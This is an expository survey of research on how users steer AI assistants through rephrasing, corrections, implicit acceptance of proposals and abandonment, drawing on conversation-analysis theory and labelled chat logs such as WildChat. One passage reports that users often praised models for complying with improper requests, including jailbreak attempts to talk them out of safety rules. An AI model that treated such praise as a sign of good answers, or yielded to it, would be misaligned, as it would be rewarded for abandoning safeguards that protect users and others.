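# How people steer AI assistants through indirect feedback, dissatisfaction and step-by-step changes to a task

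## How people signal acceptance and trouble in conversation

An AI assistant is a program such as ChatGPT, built on a large language model (LLM), that answers requests typed in ordinary language. Few people fully describe what they want. They type a short request, read the response, and then rephrase the request, add a condition they hadn't thought to mention, complain, or leave. A request that leaves out something the assistant needs is *underspecified*. *Steering* is anything the user does after the first request that changes what the assistant does next. A *turn* is one message from either side. The task itself often changes over several turns as the user adds constraints and preferences, which is called *incremental reshaping*.

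Users often steer assistants in ways that are hard to interpret. A user who answers a travel plan with a question about trams may have accepted the plan or skipped most of it. People have the same problem with each other, and psychologists and sociologists worked out how they cope with it decades before ChatGPT. Researchers who study assistants have borrowed many terms from that work.

### Common ground

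*Common ground* is what both sides of a conversation have established as shared. In *Contributing to Discourse*, Clark and Schaefer (1989) describe two phases in adding to it. In the first, presentation, Ann tells Bob "She's leaving", meaning that Connie is leaving her job. In the second, acceptance, Bob gives some evidence that he understood. The second phase is necessary because Bob may not have heard, or he may think Ann means Diane, or that Connie is leaving her husband. The contribution is complete once both of them believe that Bob has understood well enough for current purposes.

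One example comes from recordings of British conversation. A man asks how much time Norman gets off. The other man says "pardon", hears the question again and answers "oh, only Friday and Monday". That answer also shows which question he heard. If he had named a monthly salary, the first man would have known at once that something had gone wrong.

Clark and Schaefer rank the evidence a listener can give, roughly from weakest to strongest: continued attention, starting a relevant next contribution, an acknowledgement such as "uh huh", a paraphrase, and a word-for-word repetition. Typed chat removes much of this evidence. An assistant cannot see a nod or tell whether a silent user is reading carefully or has walked away, and users rarely paraphrase its answers back to it. Often the only evidence it has is the user's next message and whether that message follows on from the last reply.

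The next turn counts as acceptance only if it follows on from the previous one. In another recording, a teacher is describing his pupils when a listener asks one boy's name. The teacher carries on about the other pupils, and the listener lets the question drop. Clark and Schaefer conclude that the question never became part of the conversation, because the teacher went on to something else. *Grounding in Communication* (Clark and Brennan, 1991) gives a more general reason for requiring signs of acceptance, which is that people who looked only for signs of misunderstanding would often accept things they had little justification for accepting. An AI assistant makes this mistake when it treats the lack of an objection as agreement.

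"Acceptance" here means accepting that one has understood. A person can understand a dinner invitation and still turn it down. Understanding and agreement both matter with assistants, since a user may misread a proposal or may understand it and not want it, and a log can look the same in either case.

Clark and Brennan also explain why first requests contain so little detail. People try to minimise the work that both sides do together, so a speaker who is short of time or doesn't know the listener well will give a rough version and let the listener help to fix it. By that logic, a five-word request followed by two corrections is a normal way to save effort. The exchange takes a lot of work only when the listener is bad at helping to fix the request.

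### Repair

*The Preference for Self-Correction in the Organization of Repair in Conversation* (Schegloff, Jefferson and Sacks, 1977) uses *repair* for the ways people deal with trouble in speaking, hearing or understanding. It uses this term instead of "correction" because speakers also repair talk that contains no audible error, as when they search for a name, and leave many real errors uncorrected. For steering assistants, the relevant repairs are those that directly correct a misunderstanding or an error.

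Speakers mostly repair their own talk, either within the same turn or just after it. When listeners start a repair, they nearly always do so in the next turn, with "Huh?" or "Who?" or "You mean...?". The case that matters most for assistants comes one turn later, when the speaker corrects a misunderstanding that the listener's reply revealed. In an example from the 1977 paper, Annie asks which ones are closed and which are open. Zebrach points at several, and Annie explains that she meant the roads, not the shelters. She could not have corrected him earlier, because she didn't know he had misunderstood until he replied.

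In *Third Turn Repair*, Schegloff describes third position repair, in which a speaker says something, the reply reveals a misunderstanding, and the speaker corrects it, typically with "No, I don't mean X, I mean Y." He distinguishes this from cases where speakers correct their own mistakes after a reply that shows no misunderstanding. For example, a woman says that someone is going to make his own paintings, her listener murmurs "mm hmm", and she changes "paintings" to "frames". Chat logs contain both kinds of correction, and "I mean" can introduce either, but only third position repair shows that the assistant misread the request.

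Schegloff's *Repair after Next Turn* (1992) describes this kind of repair as the last defence of shared understanding that the structure of conversation provides. If the user doesn't correct a misunderstanding then, later turns tend to build on it.

### Six reactions to a proposal

Assistants also make proposals. *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) defines a proposal as a choice the assistant puts forward about how it will proceed, as opposed to advice for the user to act on, and sorts the user's next message into six kinds. In one scenario, an assistant offers to accept every invitation whenever the user's calendar is free. The replies below are from the paper or adapted to fit this scenario.

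| Reaction | Example reply | What it settles |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit validation | "Perfect, make that the default going forward." | The arrangement stands |
| Implicit acceptance | "Send me Marta's address once you've replied." | This invitation, perhaps no others |
| Acceptance within limits | "Fine, but only for people from painting class." | The arrangement stands for one group |
| Revision | "Draft the replies and I'll send them." | A different arrangement stands |
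| Rejection | "No, leave my invitations alone." | The assistant should not do it |
| No uptake | "How do I get grass stains out of jeans?" | Nothing |

Implicit acceptance, in which the user moves a proposed activity along without saying yes to it, causes the most difficulty and is far more common in real logs than outright agreement. In one of Chen and colleagues' constructed histories, the assistant proposes to register the user for in-person sessions, and the user answers, "Email me the schedule and the address." This reply is good evidence that the user accepts this registration, but it doesn't reliably show whether they would accept the next one.

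The definition of acceptance can differ even within a single paper. When Chen and colleagues checked the replies for their benchmark, they counted building on a proposal, say with "while you're at it", as accepting it. But when they labelled real conversations, they used a separate category for building on a proposal without agreeing to it. Any figure for how often users "accept" an assistant's suggestions depends on which rule the annotators followed.

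A user who doesn't take up a proposal hasn't necessarily rejected it. They may have missed it, disliked it, or been thinking about something else. By Clark and Schaefer's standard, the proposal has not entered common ground, so an assistant that acts on it later is acting on its own idea.

### Complaints, and the trouble with the word "implicit"

A second scheme covers reactions to answers. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024), in *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful*, look for feedback that users give unprompted in their next message, and divide the negative kind into four:

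- Rephrasing. The user asks for the same thing again in other words, often as if the first answer had never arrived.
- Pointing out an error without a correction, as in "That's incorrect."
- Pointing out an error with a correction, as in "No, I wanted..."
- Asking for clarification. The user asks for something the answer should have contained, or doubts it: "Are you sure?"

In the last category, the user clarifies something for the assistant; it doesn't cover the assistant asking what the user meant. A fifth category covers praise. Don-Yehiya and colleagues left out one category from an earlier scheme, in which the user notices an error and carries on regardless, so their scheme misses dissatisfaction that users don't express. Such cases leave no words to find, and annotators could detect them only if someone had separately marked the assistant's errors.

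Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, use these categories but call them "implicit user feedback". Their opening example, "Could you label y-axis in this plot?", is a fairly explicit request, and "that's wrong", which they also count as implicit, is even more explicit. Don-Yehiya and colleagues call the same signals explicit, and set aside as implicit the case of a user who just moves on to the next question. These signals all appear in the user's own message rather than through a rating button, so *in-conversation feedback* is a safer name. *Indirect feedback* is the part of it that shows something is wrong or wanted without saying what to change, such as a repeated request or a bare "That's incorrect."

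The label "negative" can also mislead. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026), by Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, gives the example of a user who asks for a pasta recipe and later says that it should be vegan. The scheme classes this as pointing out an error with a correction, although the recipe was a good answer to the original request. The paper also used a language model to judge whether each piece of negative feedback held for everyone who might ask the same question, and 47.9% of cases did. Some of the rest is presumably noise, but some of it is users changing the task step by step, which the labels count as failure.

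Web search researchers have long treated clicks, time spent on a page, reworded queries and abandoned queries as signs of whether people found what they wanted. Kim, Choi and colleagues, in *Satisfaction*, applied this idea to Cue:, a conversational search engine from the Korean company Naver. They took 2,061 exchanges from its live logs, had trained evaluators rate the answers, and found that users in the poorly rated exchanges more often reworded their request or reacted directly to the response. The evaluators were not the users, so the finding links users' behaviour to an outsider's opinion of the answer. In conversation, users can also react in ways that a results page doesn't allow, such as criticising an answer or asking for it as a table.

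### A worked conversation

This invented example illustrates the labels. Rosa asks an assistant to plan three days in Lisbon, and it suggests six sights a day, nearly all on foot. In her second message, she asks for three days in Lisbon again, "but relaxed". The assistant cuts the plan to three sights a day, with the castle on day one and a museum on day two, and proposes starting each morning with a climb to a viewpoint. In her third message, Rosa asks, "Which tram goes to the castle?" The assistant names one and leaves the climbs in. Her fourth message is, "Day two still isn't right." The assistant guesses that the museum is the problem and replaces it with a market. "No, the museum was fine," she writes in her fifth message, "I meant the climb." The assistant puts the museum back, drops all the climbs and offers taxis for the uphill stretches. Her sixth message is, "Perfect. Does the hotel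 have a lift?"

| User turn | Label | Readings still open |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First request, underspecified | Almost any kind of trip |
| 2 | Rephrasing, with a new constraint | Dislikes rushing; has small children; cannot walk far |
| 3 | Implicit acceptance of the castle, no uptake of the climbs | The same, or she just likes trams |
| 4 | Error pointed out without a correction | The museum, the climb or the length of the day is wrong |
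| 5 | Error pointed out with a correction; third position repair | She wants little climbing, from taste or from need |
| 6 | Explicit validation of the taxis, then a new question | Bad knee, elderly parent, pushchair, wheelchair, heavy luggage |

Rosa never states her goal, which is a trip with as little climbing as possible, and an assistant could first infer it at turn 5. Her earlier question about the tram is only a hint, because many visitors to Lisbon want to ride one. By turn 5 she has also asked for a relaxed trip and complained about the climb, so an assistant could reasonably reduce the climbing on all three days. Her question about a lift at turn 6 makes a need more likely than a preference, since someone who merely dislikes steep streets has less reason to ask. The log doesn't show what the need is, so the assistant would have to ask. The answer affects the plan because a tram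 with steps at the door may suit someone with a sore knee but is no use to a wheelchair user.

Turn 5 also makes Rosa's silence about the climbs in turn 3, which had looked harmless, look like the first sign of trouble. Clark and Schaefer observe that in ordinary talk, too, participants can work out what some utterances were doing only after hearing later ones. People who label a finished log have that hindsight, and so do LLM annotators in set-ups like that of Liu and colleagues, who supply the entire conversation and ask for a label on every user turn. An assistant in the middle of the conversation has only the turns so far, so a goal that seems obvious to an annotator labelling turn 3 may not have been obvious to the assistant at that point.

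### Labelling real conversations

Most of the data comes from two public collections. For *WildChat* (2024), Zhao, Ren and colleagues gave free access to ChatGPT to people who agreed to share their transcripts. The collection holds 1,039,785 conversations from April 2023 to May 1, 2024, mostly with GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4, according to *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026). Each conversation comes with a rough location and a scrambled internet address, so researchers can guess which conversations belong to the same person. A later release, WildChat-4.8M, runs to July 2025 but has huge unexplained spikes in traffic towards the end. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) therefore uses only the conversations from before September 2024, and it treats findings about individual users with caution.

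LMSYS-Chat-1M (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) contains one million conversations with 25 models, collected from a demonstration site for the Vicuna model and from Chatbot Arena, where people compare models' answers. *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026) notes that it has less information than WildChat about who was typing. Liu and colleagues find that its conversations are shorter, with more edge cases and ill-defined tasks, and think that WildChat is closer to real needs. A complaint in LMSYS-Chat-1M may come from someone who is testing a model and has no use for the answer. Don-Yehiya and colleagues found only 334,319 conversations in which the user wrote more than once, so about two thirds of the collection cannot contain in-conversation feedback. The models in both LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat are far behind current ones.

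To count how often each category occurs in such logs, researchers define the categories and have people label the conversations. Because this is slow, they label large samples with an *LLM annotator*, a language model that receives the definitions and a conversation and returns the labels. They then compare its labels with a smaller set assigned by hand.

Raw agreement between two annotators flatters them when one label dominates. If each marks 10 messages in 100 as feedback, they would agree on 82 by chance alone. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

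$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the observed share of agreement and $p_e$ the share expected by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. If those two annotators agree on 90 messages, kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / 0.18, or about 0.44. Had each marked half the messages as feedback, the same 90% would give 0.80.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues report a kappa of 0.65 between two human annotators on whether a message contains feedback at all, and Liu and colleagues report 0.70. The kappa falls to 0.60 with Liu and colleagues' full set of six labels (the four complaints, praise and no feedback). So people mostly agree, but they dispute a good many cases.

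Early LLM annotators did worse. In the 2024 study, an open model, Mixtral, flagged 134 pieces of feedback where a human had found 101, and only 58 matched. Many of the mismatches were arguable. One user said he was interested in how the model worked and, after its answer, asked, "Can I make you on my own computer?" Mixtral labelled this a request for clarification, but the human reader saw a new question. Rosa's tram question would split annotators in the same way. Liu and colleagues raised GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on the six labels from 22.3% to 49.0% with a better prompt when it had to label every turn. Newer studies add checks. Chen and colleagues, for example, had one model find candidate proposals in WildChat and a second, with reasoning switched on, verify each of them.

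Agreement also depends heavily on where the conversations come from. Two people who labelled Chen and colleagues' constructed replies reached a kappa of 0.91, but the researchers had kept only replies whose meaning three separate automatic checks agreed on. In the 2026 study by Don-Yehiya and colleagues, a strong LLM judged whether a revised answer had fixed the problem that the feedback raised. The LLM and human judges agreed with a kappa of 0.81 when the researchers had planted the error themselves, but 0.24 on feedback from real users. When a user writes only "that's wrong" without saying what would be right, neither the human nor the model has anything to check the new answer against.

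## Public chat logs labelled turn by turn

Estimates of the share of user messages that react to an assistant's answers range from about 4% to more than 90%, and both figures come from WildChat. Most of the gap comes from which messages the researchers counted as reactions, which conversations they looked at, and who or what did the labelling.

### Every message labelled

The high figure comes from Liu and colleagues. Earlier annotators had marked only the messages in which they saw feedback, which shows what feedback looks like but not how much of a conversation it takes up. Liu and colleagues went through 109 conversations and gave every user message after the first request a label: praise, one of the four kinds of complaint, or no feedback. Two of the authors both labelled about 54 of the conversations. Their kappa was 0.74 when they only had to choose between praise, complaint and neither.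 They dropped one conversation because of a faulty label, which leaves these counts of messages that held feedback:

| User's message | LMSYS-Chat-1M (74 conversations) | WildChat (34 conversations) |
|---|---|---|
| Second | 43 of 74 (58%) | 30 of 34 (88%) |
| Third | 26 of 32 (81%) | 24 of 30 (80%) |
| Fourth | 13 of 17 (76%) | 26 of 29 (90%) |
| Fifth or later | 24 of 25 (96%) | 85 of 86 (99%) |
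| All | 106 of 148 (72%) | 165 of 179 (92%) |

Complaints were common in the later messages and praise was rare. The rise in complaints is partly due to which users kept writing. Only 32 of the 74 LMSYS-Chat-1M conversations reached a third message. Someone who is happy with the first answer has little reason to write again, so the lower rows mostly cover people who still wanted something.

The choice of conversations further inflates the LMSYS-Chat-1M column. Liu and colleagues reused the conversations that Don-Yehiya and colleagues had released, all of which contained feedback. One author had read all 223 usable conversations in the original sample and found feedback in 77, so the table leaves out about 146 conversations without feedback. Including them lowers the share of second messages with feedback from 58% (43 of 74) to about 20% (43 of roughly 220). For all later messages, the share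 falls from 72% to about 24%, assuming the missing conversations were as long as the others.

WildChat needs a different explanation, because Liu and colleagues picked those 34 conversations at random. With so few conversations, sampling error alone allows a rate from about 73% to 95% for the second message. At most 29 conversations reached a fifth message, so a few long ones may account for most of the 86 later messages. But neither problem could bring the rate near 4%. The definition of a complaint probably matters more. It includes a request for something that the answer should have contained, and in a long chat about one piece of writing or code, an annotator can read almost any further request that way.

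The paper's figures for the total are also inconsistent. The counts above put feedback in 83% of later messages across both collections. The scores for an automatic detector on the fully labelled set imply 67% when the choice is between feedback and no feedback, while the averages for the three-way choice imply about a quarter. Liu and colleagues conclude that feedback makes up more than half of users' messages later in a conversation. That may well be true of long conversations, but the evidence is weaker than it appears from the table.

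The mix of reactions is easier to interpret in the 2024 sample, which contains 101 pieces of feedback. Don-Yehiya and colleagues counted 37 rephrasings, 24 requests for clarification, 18 errors pointed out with a correction, 13 pointed out without one, and 9 cases of praise. Rephrasings and errors pointed out without a correction make up about half the total. In those cases the user signalled a problem without explaining what was wrong with the answer or how to fix it, although a rephrasing sometimes adds a useful detail. Don-Yehiya and colleagues suggest that praise is rare because users gain nothing by thanking the assistant, while correcting it may get them a better answer.

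They also think that people give more feedback as assistants improve. In 100 conversations with a chatbot from 2019, other annotators found 48 chatbot errors and only 11 pieces of user feedback. The 2024 feedback rate was more than twice as high. The users and settings differed, so the comparison is suggestive at best, but the 2019 conversations do show that people can let most errors pass.

### A much lower count from the same collection

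In *WildFeedback*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4o to label 148,715 multi-turn WildChat conversations. They gave it nine signs of satisfaction to look for, such as thanks, jokes and following the assistant's advice, and nine signs of dissatisfaction, such as asking for a revision, complaining about style and pointing out a factual mistake.

GPT-4o marked 27,711 of 628,467 messages as dissatisfied (4.4%) and 8,186 as satisfied (1.3%). At least one dissatisfied message appeared in 13,582 conversations, and at least one satisfied message appeared in 5,447. Shi and colleagues say that about 12.8% of the conversations contained either kind of message. That figure is the sum of the two groups, so it counts conversations with both kinds twice, and the true share is between 9.1% and 12.8%.

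The counts are probably too low. Four expert annotators labelled 50 of the conversations by hand, more than 500 messages in all. They agreed fairly well about satisfaction (kappa 0.70) and less well about dissatisfaction (0.54), then discussed their disagreements and settled on final labels. GPT-4o had found only 48.4% of the messages they finally labelled as dissatisfied.

The accuracy, precision and recall that Shi and colleagues report for this check are consistent only if the experts marked about 30% of the messages as dissatisfied and GPT-4o marked about 17%. The paper describes the 50 conversations as a random sample, yet GPT-4o's rate for the whole collection was 4.4%. Perhaps the sample wasn't typical, or the large run worked differently from the check. Either way, estimates for the same collection, using the same definition, range from about 4% to 30%.

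Half of the reasons the experts gave for marking dissatisfaction (50.4%) were requests to revise, and another 18.6% were factual errors. The "revision" label covers any explicit request to change the last answer, as well as asking similar questions repeatedly. Rosa's second message, asking for the same three days "but relaxed", would count as dissatisfaction here, even though she was also telling the assistant something for the first time. Many of the turns labelled as dissatisfaction must therefore include step-by-step changes to a task.

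### Why the published rates differ

Labelling schemes disagree about what it means when a user receives a story they asked for and replies, "Can you make it longer?" Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding*, use that message as an example of a follow-up, which they take as a sign that the user and assistant understand each other. Shi and colleagues would classify it as a request to revise, and therefore as dissatisfaction. Liu and colleagues also treat a request for a more detailed answer as negative feedback. *WildReward* (2026) instead counts relevant follow-up questions as implicit positive feedback. The labelling instructions in *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (2026) avoid this conflict by separating requests to continue or clarify from open praise and criticism.

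*The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) uses the widest definition. It used GPT-4o to sort WildChat messages into four types, one of which covers any message in which the user refines the request, clarifies it or gives feedback. That type made up 83.15% of user messages after the fifth turn, which is close to what Liu and colleagues found at that depth. Both figures suggest that most people late in a long chat are still working on the same task, but the labels don't measure how many of them are unhappy.

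The measured rate of feedback also depends on whether it is counted by turn or by conversation. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) describes a chat tool for programmers in which users pressed a rating button on about 200 of 36,000 turns. That is 0.6% of turns but 2% of conversations, because a conversation counts as rated if any of its turns was rated. The gap can be wider when conversations are longer.

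The samples also differ. *Beyond Fluent Responses* (2026) uses 107 dialogues from a dataset of ChatGPT answers that users reported as dissatisfying, and 17.8% of the 824 user messages came straight after such an answer. These users labelled their own dissatisfaction, which outside annotators can only infer. But the dialogues are in the dataset because something went wrong in them, and the user's next message may not express any displeasure. *PersonaForge* (2026) reports that users explicitly signalled errors in 38.7% of multi-turn sessions with agents, meaning assistants that run tools and edit files. It detected these signals with a word list, which would miss Rosa's second message.

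Automatic detectors add their own errors. On the fully labelled set, GPT-4o-mini found only 35.9% of the feedback, even with the improved prompt that Liu and colleagues wrote for it. Their percentages work out to the model finding 66 of 184 feedback messages and wrongly flagging 42 others. Its flags were right 61% of the time, while by the same scores random flagging would have been right 67% of the time. On short excerpts, the model found 69.2% of the feedback.

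A detector can produce a plausible total even when it flags the wrong messages. The Mixtral model that Don-Yehiya and colleagues used flagged feedback in 34.5% of the multi-turn conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M. A human reader had found feedback in 77 of 223 hand-labelled conversations, also 34.5%. But fewer than half of the model's flags in that sample matched the reader's, so its false alarms roughly offset the feedback it missed. When the researchers removed the categories from the prompt and asked only for text that showed how satisfied the user was, the model returned 693 passages, none of which matched the reader's labels.

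| Study | Conversations | What counted | Who or what labelled | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues | Multi-turn WildChat | Nine signs of dissatisfaction | GPT-4o | 4.4% of messages, 9.1% of conversations |
| *Beyond Fluent Responses* | Dialogues from a dataset of dissatisfying answers | Any message after such an answer | The users | 17.8% of messages |
| Don-Yehiya and colleagues | Multi-turn LMSYS-Chat-1M | Praise and four kinds of complaint | One of the authors | 35% of conversations |
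| *PersonaForge* | Multi-turn agent sessions | Explicit error signals | A word list | 38.7% of sessions |
| *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* | WildChat after the fifth turn | Any refinement, clarification or feedback | GPT-4o | 83.15% of messages |
| Liu and colleagues | 34 random WildChat conversations | Praise and four kinds of complaint | The authors | 92% of later messages |

All of these count something the user typed, so they leave out failures that drew no reaction. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* looks for those failures in WildChat.

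### What users do with a proposal

People react even less directly to an assistant's proposals than to its answers. Chen and colleagues sampled 1,796 English conversations from the later WildChat release, each with at least three user messages. They found 395 proposals among the 9,410 assistant replies that a user answered, about one for every 24 replies.

Users built on 163 of the proposals (41.3%) without explicitly agreeing to them, ignored 96 (24.3%) and revised 85 (21.5%). They explicitly accepted 29 (7.3%), rejected 14 (3.5%) and accepted 8 (2.0%) within limits. Language models found the proposals and labelled the reactions. The paper's human annotators checked its constructed benchmark but not this count, so the exact shares may change. The order of the largest groups probably wouldn't, since implicit acceptance is more than five times as common as explicit acceptance.

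An assistant that goes ahead unless the user objects would act on 296 of the 395 proposals, all except those the user revised or rejected. The user had agreed in words in 37 of those cases, and in 96, about a third, had given no sign of having taken in the proposal. An assistant that stopped only at a clear "no" would miss most objections, because users who wanted something different revised the proposal six times as often as they rejected it.

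An assistant that waits for a clear "yes" would instead hold back, or ask again, in the 163 cases where the user had already moved the work along. For example, if the assistant offers to draft a letter in three parts and the user sends the details for part one, asking whether three parts are all right is a nuisance.

Chen and colleagues judged that 179 of the proposals could have applied beyond the task at hand. Users implicitly accepted 53.6% of these and explicitly accepted 6.7%, a rate of explicit acceptance no higher than for the other proposals. Implicit acceptance is weak evidence of what a user will want next time, when asking one extra question is less trouble than repeating a mistake. Chen and colleagues also tested agents on 40 constructed cases. The agents later carried out the proposal 31% of the time whether the user had implicitly accepted it by building on it or had ignored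 it, compared with 43% after explicit acceptance.

### Who does the work of understanding

Shaikh and colleagues asked more broadly which side of a conversation establishes common ground. They sorted what each user and assistant message does into "grounding acts".

| Group | Act | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Advancing | Acknowledgement | "I see" |
| | Follow-up | "Can you make it longer?" |
| Disambiguating | Clarification | "What did you mean by that?" |
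| | Over-response | The assistant adds a plan and a second story that nobody requested |
| Addressing trouble | Repair | "I meant do it in JavaScript, not Python." |
| | Reformulation | The user asks for the story again in other words |
| | Restart | The user leaves and opens a new session with the same request |

The default label, "next turn", is for a message that simply answers the previous one. GPT-4o-mini assigned the labels. As a check, three authors labelled 30 conversations by hand. At first they often disagreed about whether a question was a clarification or a follow-up, but after discussing and relabelling, they reached an average kappa of 0.71.

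The data came from about 55,000 WildChat conversations, one per user, and 13,100 from Microsoft's Bing Chat. For comparison, Shaikh and colleagues used 490 conversations from MultiWOZ, a dataset in which a person plays the assistant. Users of the AI assistants repaired in 18% of their messages and reformulated in 5%, compared with 3% and 4% when a person played the assistant. The AI assistants asked for clarification in only 2% of their turns, while their users asked for it in 6%. Users also asked about 16 times as many follow-up questions as the AI assistants did, but only 1.7 times as many as the people playing the assistant. Instead of asking, the AI assistants wrote more. They gave more than the user had reasonably asked for in 45% of their turns, compared with 5% for the people playing the assistant.

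Shaikh and colleagues warn that the three datasets are hard to compare directly because their tasks differ. The repair figures are also inconsistent. Among WildChat users with more than one session, 10.7% of sessions began by repairing or rephrasing a request from the previous 30 minutes. They say this exceeds the rate of repair within conversations, but that rate is given as 18%. Perhaps the figures for repair and reformulation were swapped. Either way, the two acts together make up about 23% of messages to the real assistants and 7% of messages to the human ones.

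The restarts affect every count in the previous table, because a user who gives up and opens a new chat may leave no complaint in the old one. An annotator who reads one conversation at a time will see a short exchange and then, in a separate conversation, an ordinary first request.

Early trouble predicts later trouble. At the start, 12% of user messages in WildChat and 8% in Bing Chat dealt with trouble. After a message that did, the next one also did in 30% of cases in WildChat and 32% in Bing Chat. Success was also more likely after earlier success. In WildChat, the share of advancing acts rose from 32% to 47% after an earlier advancing act.

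The reason is less clear. The request may still be vague or the task still hard, and some people complain more than others. Two complaints in a row may also be about one mistake that the assistant failed to fix. The comparison is also between second messages that followed trouble and the rate of trouble at the outset. It would be fairer to compare them with second messages that followed no trouble, because if trouble grows more common as conversations go on, some of the rise would have happened anyway. Even with the rise, an untroubled message followed about 70% of troubled ones.

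Predicting trouble before the assistant has answered is one way to find out how much of it lies in the request. Shaikh and colleagues trained a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, to do this. Given one request that led to trouble and one that didn't, it ranked them correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. GPT-4o-mini, given only a few examples, did no better than guessing. So some requests lead to trouble whatever the assistant says, such as "write me a resume" with no facts about the person, but most of what decides the outcome can't be predicted from the first message, at least by these models.

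They then built a test, RIFTS, from 1,740 opening requests, many of them chosen because the trained model had confidently and correctly predicted what the user did next. An assistant is scored as correct if it asks a question where the user went on to need one, or answers without asking where the user didn't. Seven models from 2024 and early 2025, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, averaged 23%, below the 33% expected from guessing. The models were right 96% of the time when no question was needed and about 2% of the time otherwise, because they almost never asked anything. Using the trained model to decide when Llama 3.1 8B should ask raised Llama's score to 54%, partly because a predictor of the same kind had been used to choose the test items. The requests also gave trouble to the GPT models behind WildChat, and a newer assistant might answer many of them well enough without asking.

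### What praise is worth

Complaints mix real failures with changes of plan, and Liu and colleagues found that praise isn't a clean signal either. They took 1,000 requests that had drawn praise, 1,000 that had drawn complaints and 1,000 at random from each of the two collections, and scored them automatically for toxic language. In both collections, the requests that drew praise were slightly more toxic than the random ones. When the researchers read them, they saw that users tended to praise a model for going along with improper requests that it could have refused. Many of the praised requests in LMSYS-Chat-1M were attempts to jailbreak the model, or talk it out of its safety rules, and the users were praising it to keep it going. Users give this kind of praise to steer the assistant, so it doesn't show whether the answer was good.

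Refusals don't explain the complaints, however. They made up less than 3% of responses in every group and were about as common among the responses that drew complaints as among the rest.

Liu and colleagues also scored the requests on seven qualities, including specificity and complexity. In LMSYS-Chat-1M, praised requests averaged 0.18, compared with 0.31 for random ones. In WildChat, praised requests averaged slightly higher, at 0.33 to 0.31, and the researchers suggest that users there were praising good answers to concrete, challenging requests. The scores for individual qualities don't really support this. Praised requests in WildChat scored lower than random ones on specificity and technical accuracy, and far higher on creativity (0.55 to 0.24). It seems more likely that people were enjoying stories and poems, and that their praise reflected taste more than correctness.

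These results depend on GPT-4o-mini identifying praise correctly. On the fully labelled set, only about 26% of the messages it marked as praise were praise, so the groups are mixed and the true differences could be larger or smaller. A "satisfied" label also doesn't always mean the user was satisfied. In the hand-labelled sample of Shi and colleagues, 18% of the signs of satisfaction were "getting there", where the user says the answer is improving but isn't right yet.

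## Failures that users do not mention

Someone who reads an answer and writes nothing more may have what they need. They may also have given up, been interrupted, decided to do the job themselves, or believed a wrong answer, and the log looks the same in every case.

### What leaving can mean

Search engines had this problem first. People often read the results page and leave without clicking on anything. Counting clicks makes that look like a failure, but they may have found the answer on the page, which researchers call *good abandonment*.

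In *Measuring User Success in Randomized Search Experiments*, Hwang, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) at Microsoft asked trained judges to watch recordings of whole search sessions. The judges rated 1,895 searches that ended without a click and thought 53.2% had succeeded. The sample contains more hard sessions than ordinary traffic does, so the usual share may well be higher. An older rule for telling successful searches from failed ones scored 45% on these searches, where random guessing would score 50%. Hwang and colleagues' rule, which uses scrolling, time on the page and whether the person then reworded the query, scored 68%. Public chat logs don't record scrolling or reading time.

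People also leave because something interrupts them or because they were never looking for anything in particular, as *Query Abandonment Prediction with Recurrent Neural Models of Mouse Cursor Movements* (2021) points out. They seldom say they are leaving. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) found farewells in only 11.5% to 23.2% of conversations across three sets of chats, where people are probably more sociable than with a travel planner. The share was higher in the longest conversations, at more than half.

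Some monitoring systems treat a user leaving the conversation as a complaint. The system in *TRACE* (2026) gives an abrupt ending the same weight as a thumbs-down. The labelling rules in *Reading Between the Lines* are more careful, and include a "Cannot Judge" label for messages with too little evidence, such as an error message pasted without comment.

Users may leave a conversation because the assistant has failed. In *Should I Give Up Now?* (2024), 17 of 26 people doing software tasks with ChatGPT had moments when they wanted to stop using it. Some never explicitly gave up on it but finished the work themselves because that seemed quicker or more reliable. Yet most of the 26 rated ChatGPT's helpfulness four out of five.

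### Searching for failures without a complaint

In *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions*, Christopher Potts and Moritz Sudhof look for failures in the whole transcript, including the assistant's side. They labelled 100,000 English conversations from WildChat in two steps. First, three language models (Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4) each read every conversation and tagged signals at particular turns, such as a factual error, a self-contradiction, a correction by the user or a request too vague to answer well. The models had developed the tagging rules over several rounds, with guidance from the researchers. In the second step, Opus 4.6 used the tags to decide whether each conversation had failed and whether the user had given any sign of the failure.

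Of the 62,557 failures found, 79% were *invisible failures*, in which the user gave no overt sign that anything was wrong. Another 12% were visible, and 9% were mixed.

Potts and Sudhof sort the invisible failures into eight archetypes. The most important for steering is the *silent mismatch*, in which the assistant serves a goal the user didn't have, and the answer is plausible enough that neither side notices. If Rosa, the invented visitor to Lisbon, had closed the window after the second plan, she would have had three well-paced days with a climb every morning, which would suit someone with good knees but not her. Schegloff's last defence against misunderstanding doesn't work here, because nothing in the reply reveals one. No conversation with a silent mismatch received a "good" rating for overall quality, and this archetype had the largest share of "poor" ratings.

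The table uses Rosa's trip to illustrate six others.

| Archetype | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence trap | The assistant presents wrong information as certain, and the user accepts it | It gives the wrong closing day for the castle, and Rosa plans around it |
| Drift | The answers lose touch with the request | Rosa asks for a tram and gets a history of trams |
| Death spiral | The user keeps asking or correcting, and the answer barely changes | Three new plans all include the climb |
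| Contradiction unravel | The assistant reverses itself without admitting it | It calls the hotel step-free, then mentions its stairs |
| Partial recovery | The assistant fixes only part of a problem | It drops the climb on day two and keeps it on day three |
| Walkaway | The conversation ends with the goal unmet and no complaint | Rosa leaves after a plan that still includes the climb |

The eighth, the mystery failure, is for conversations that failed for no reason the other seven capture.

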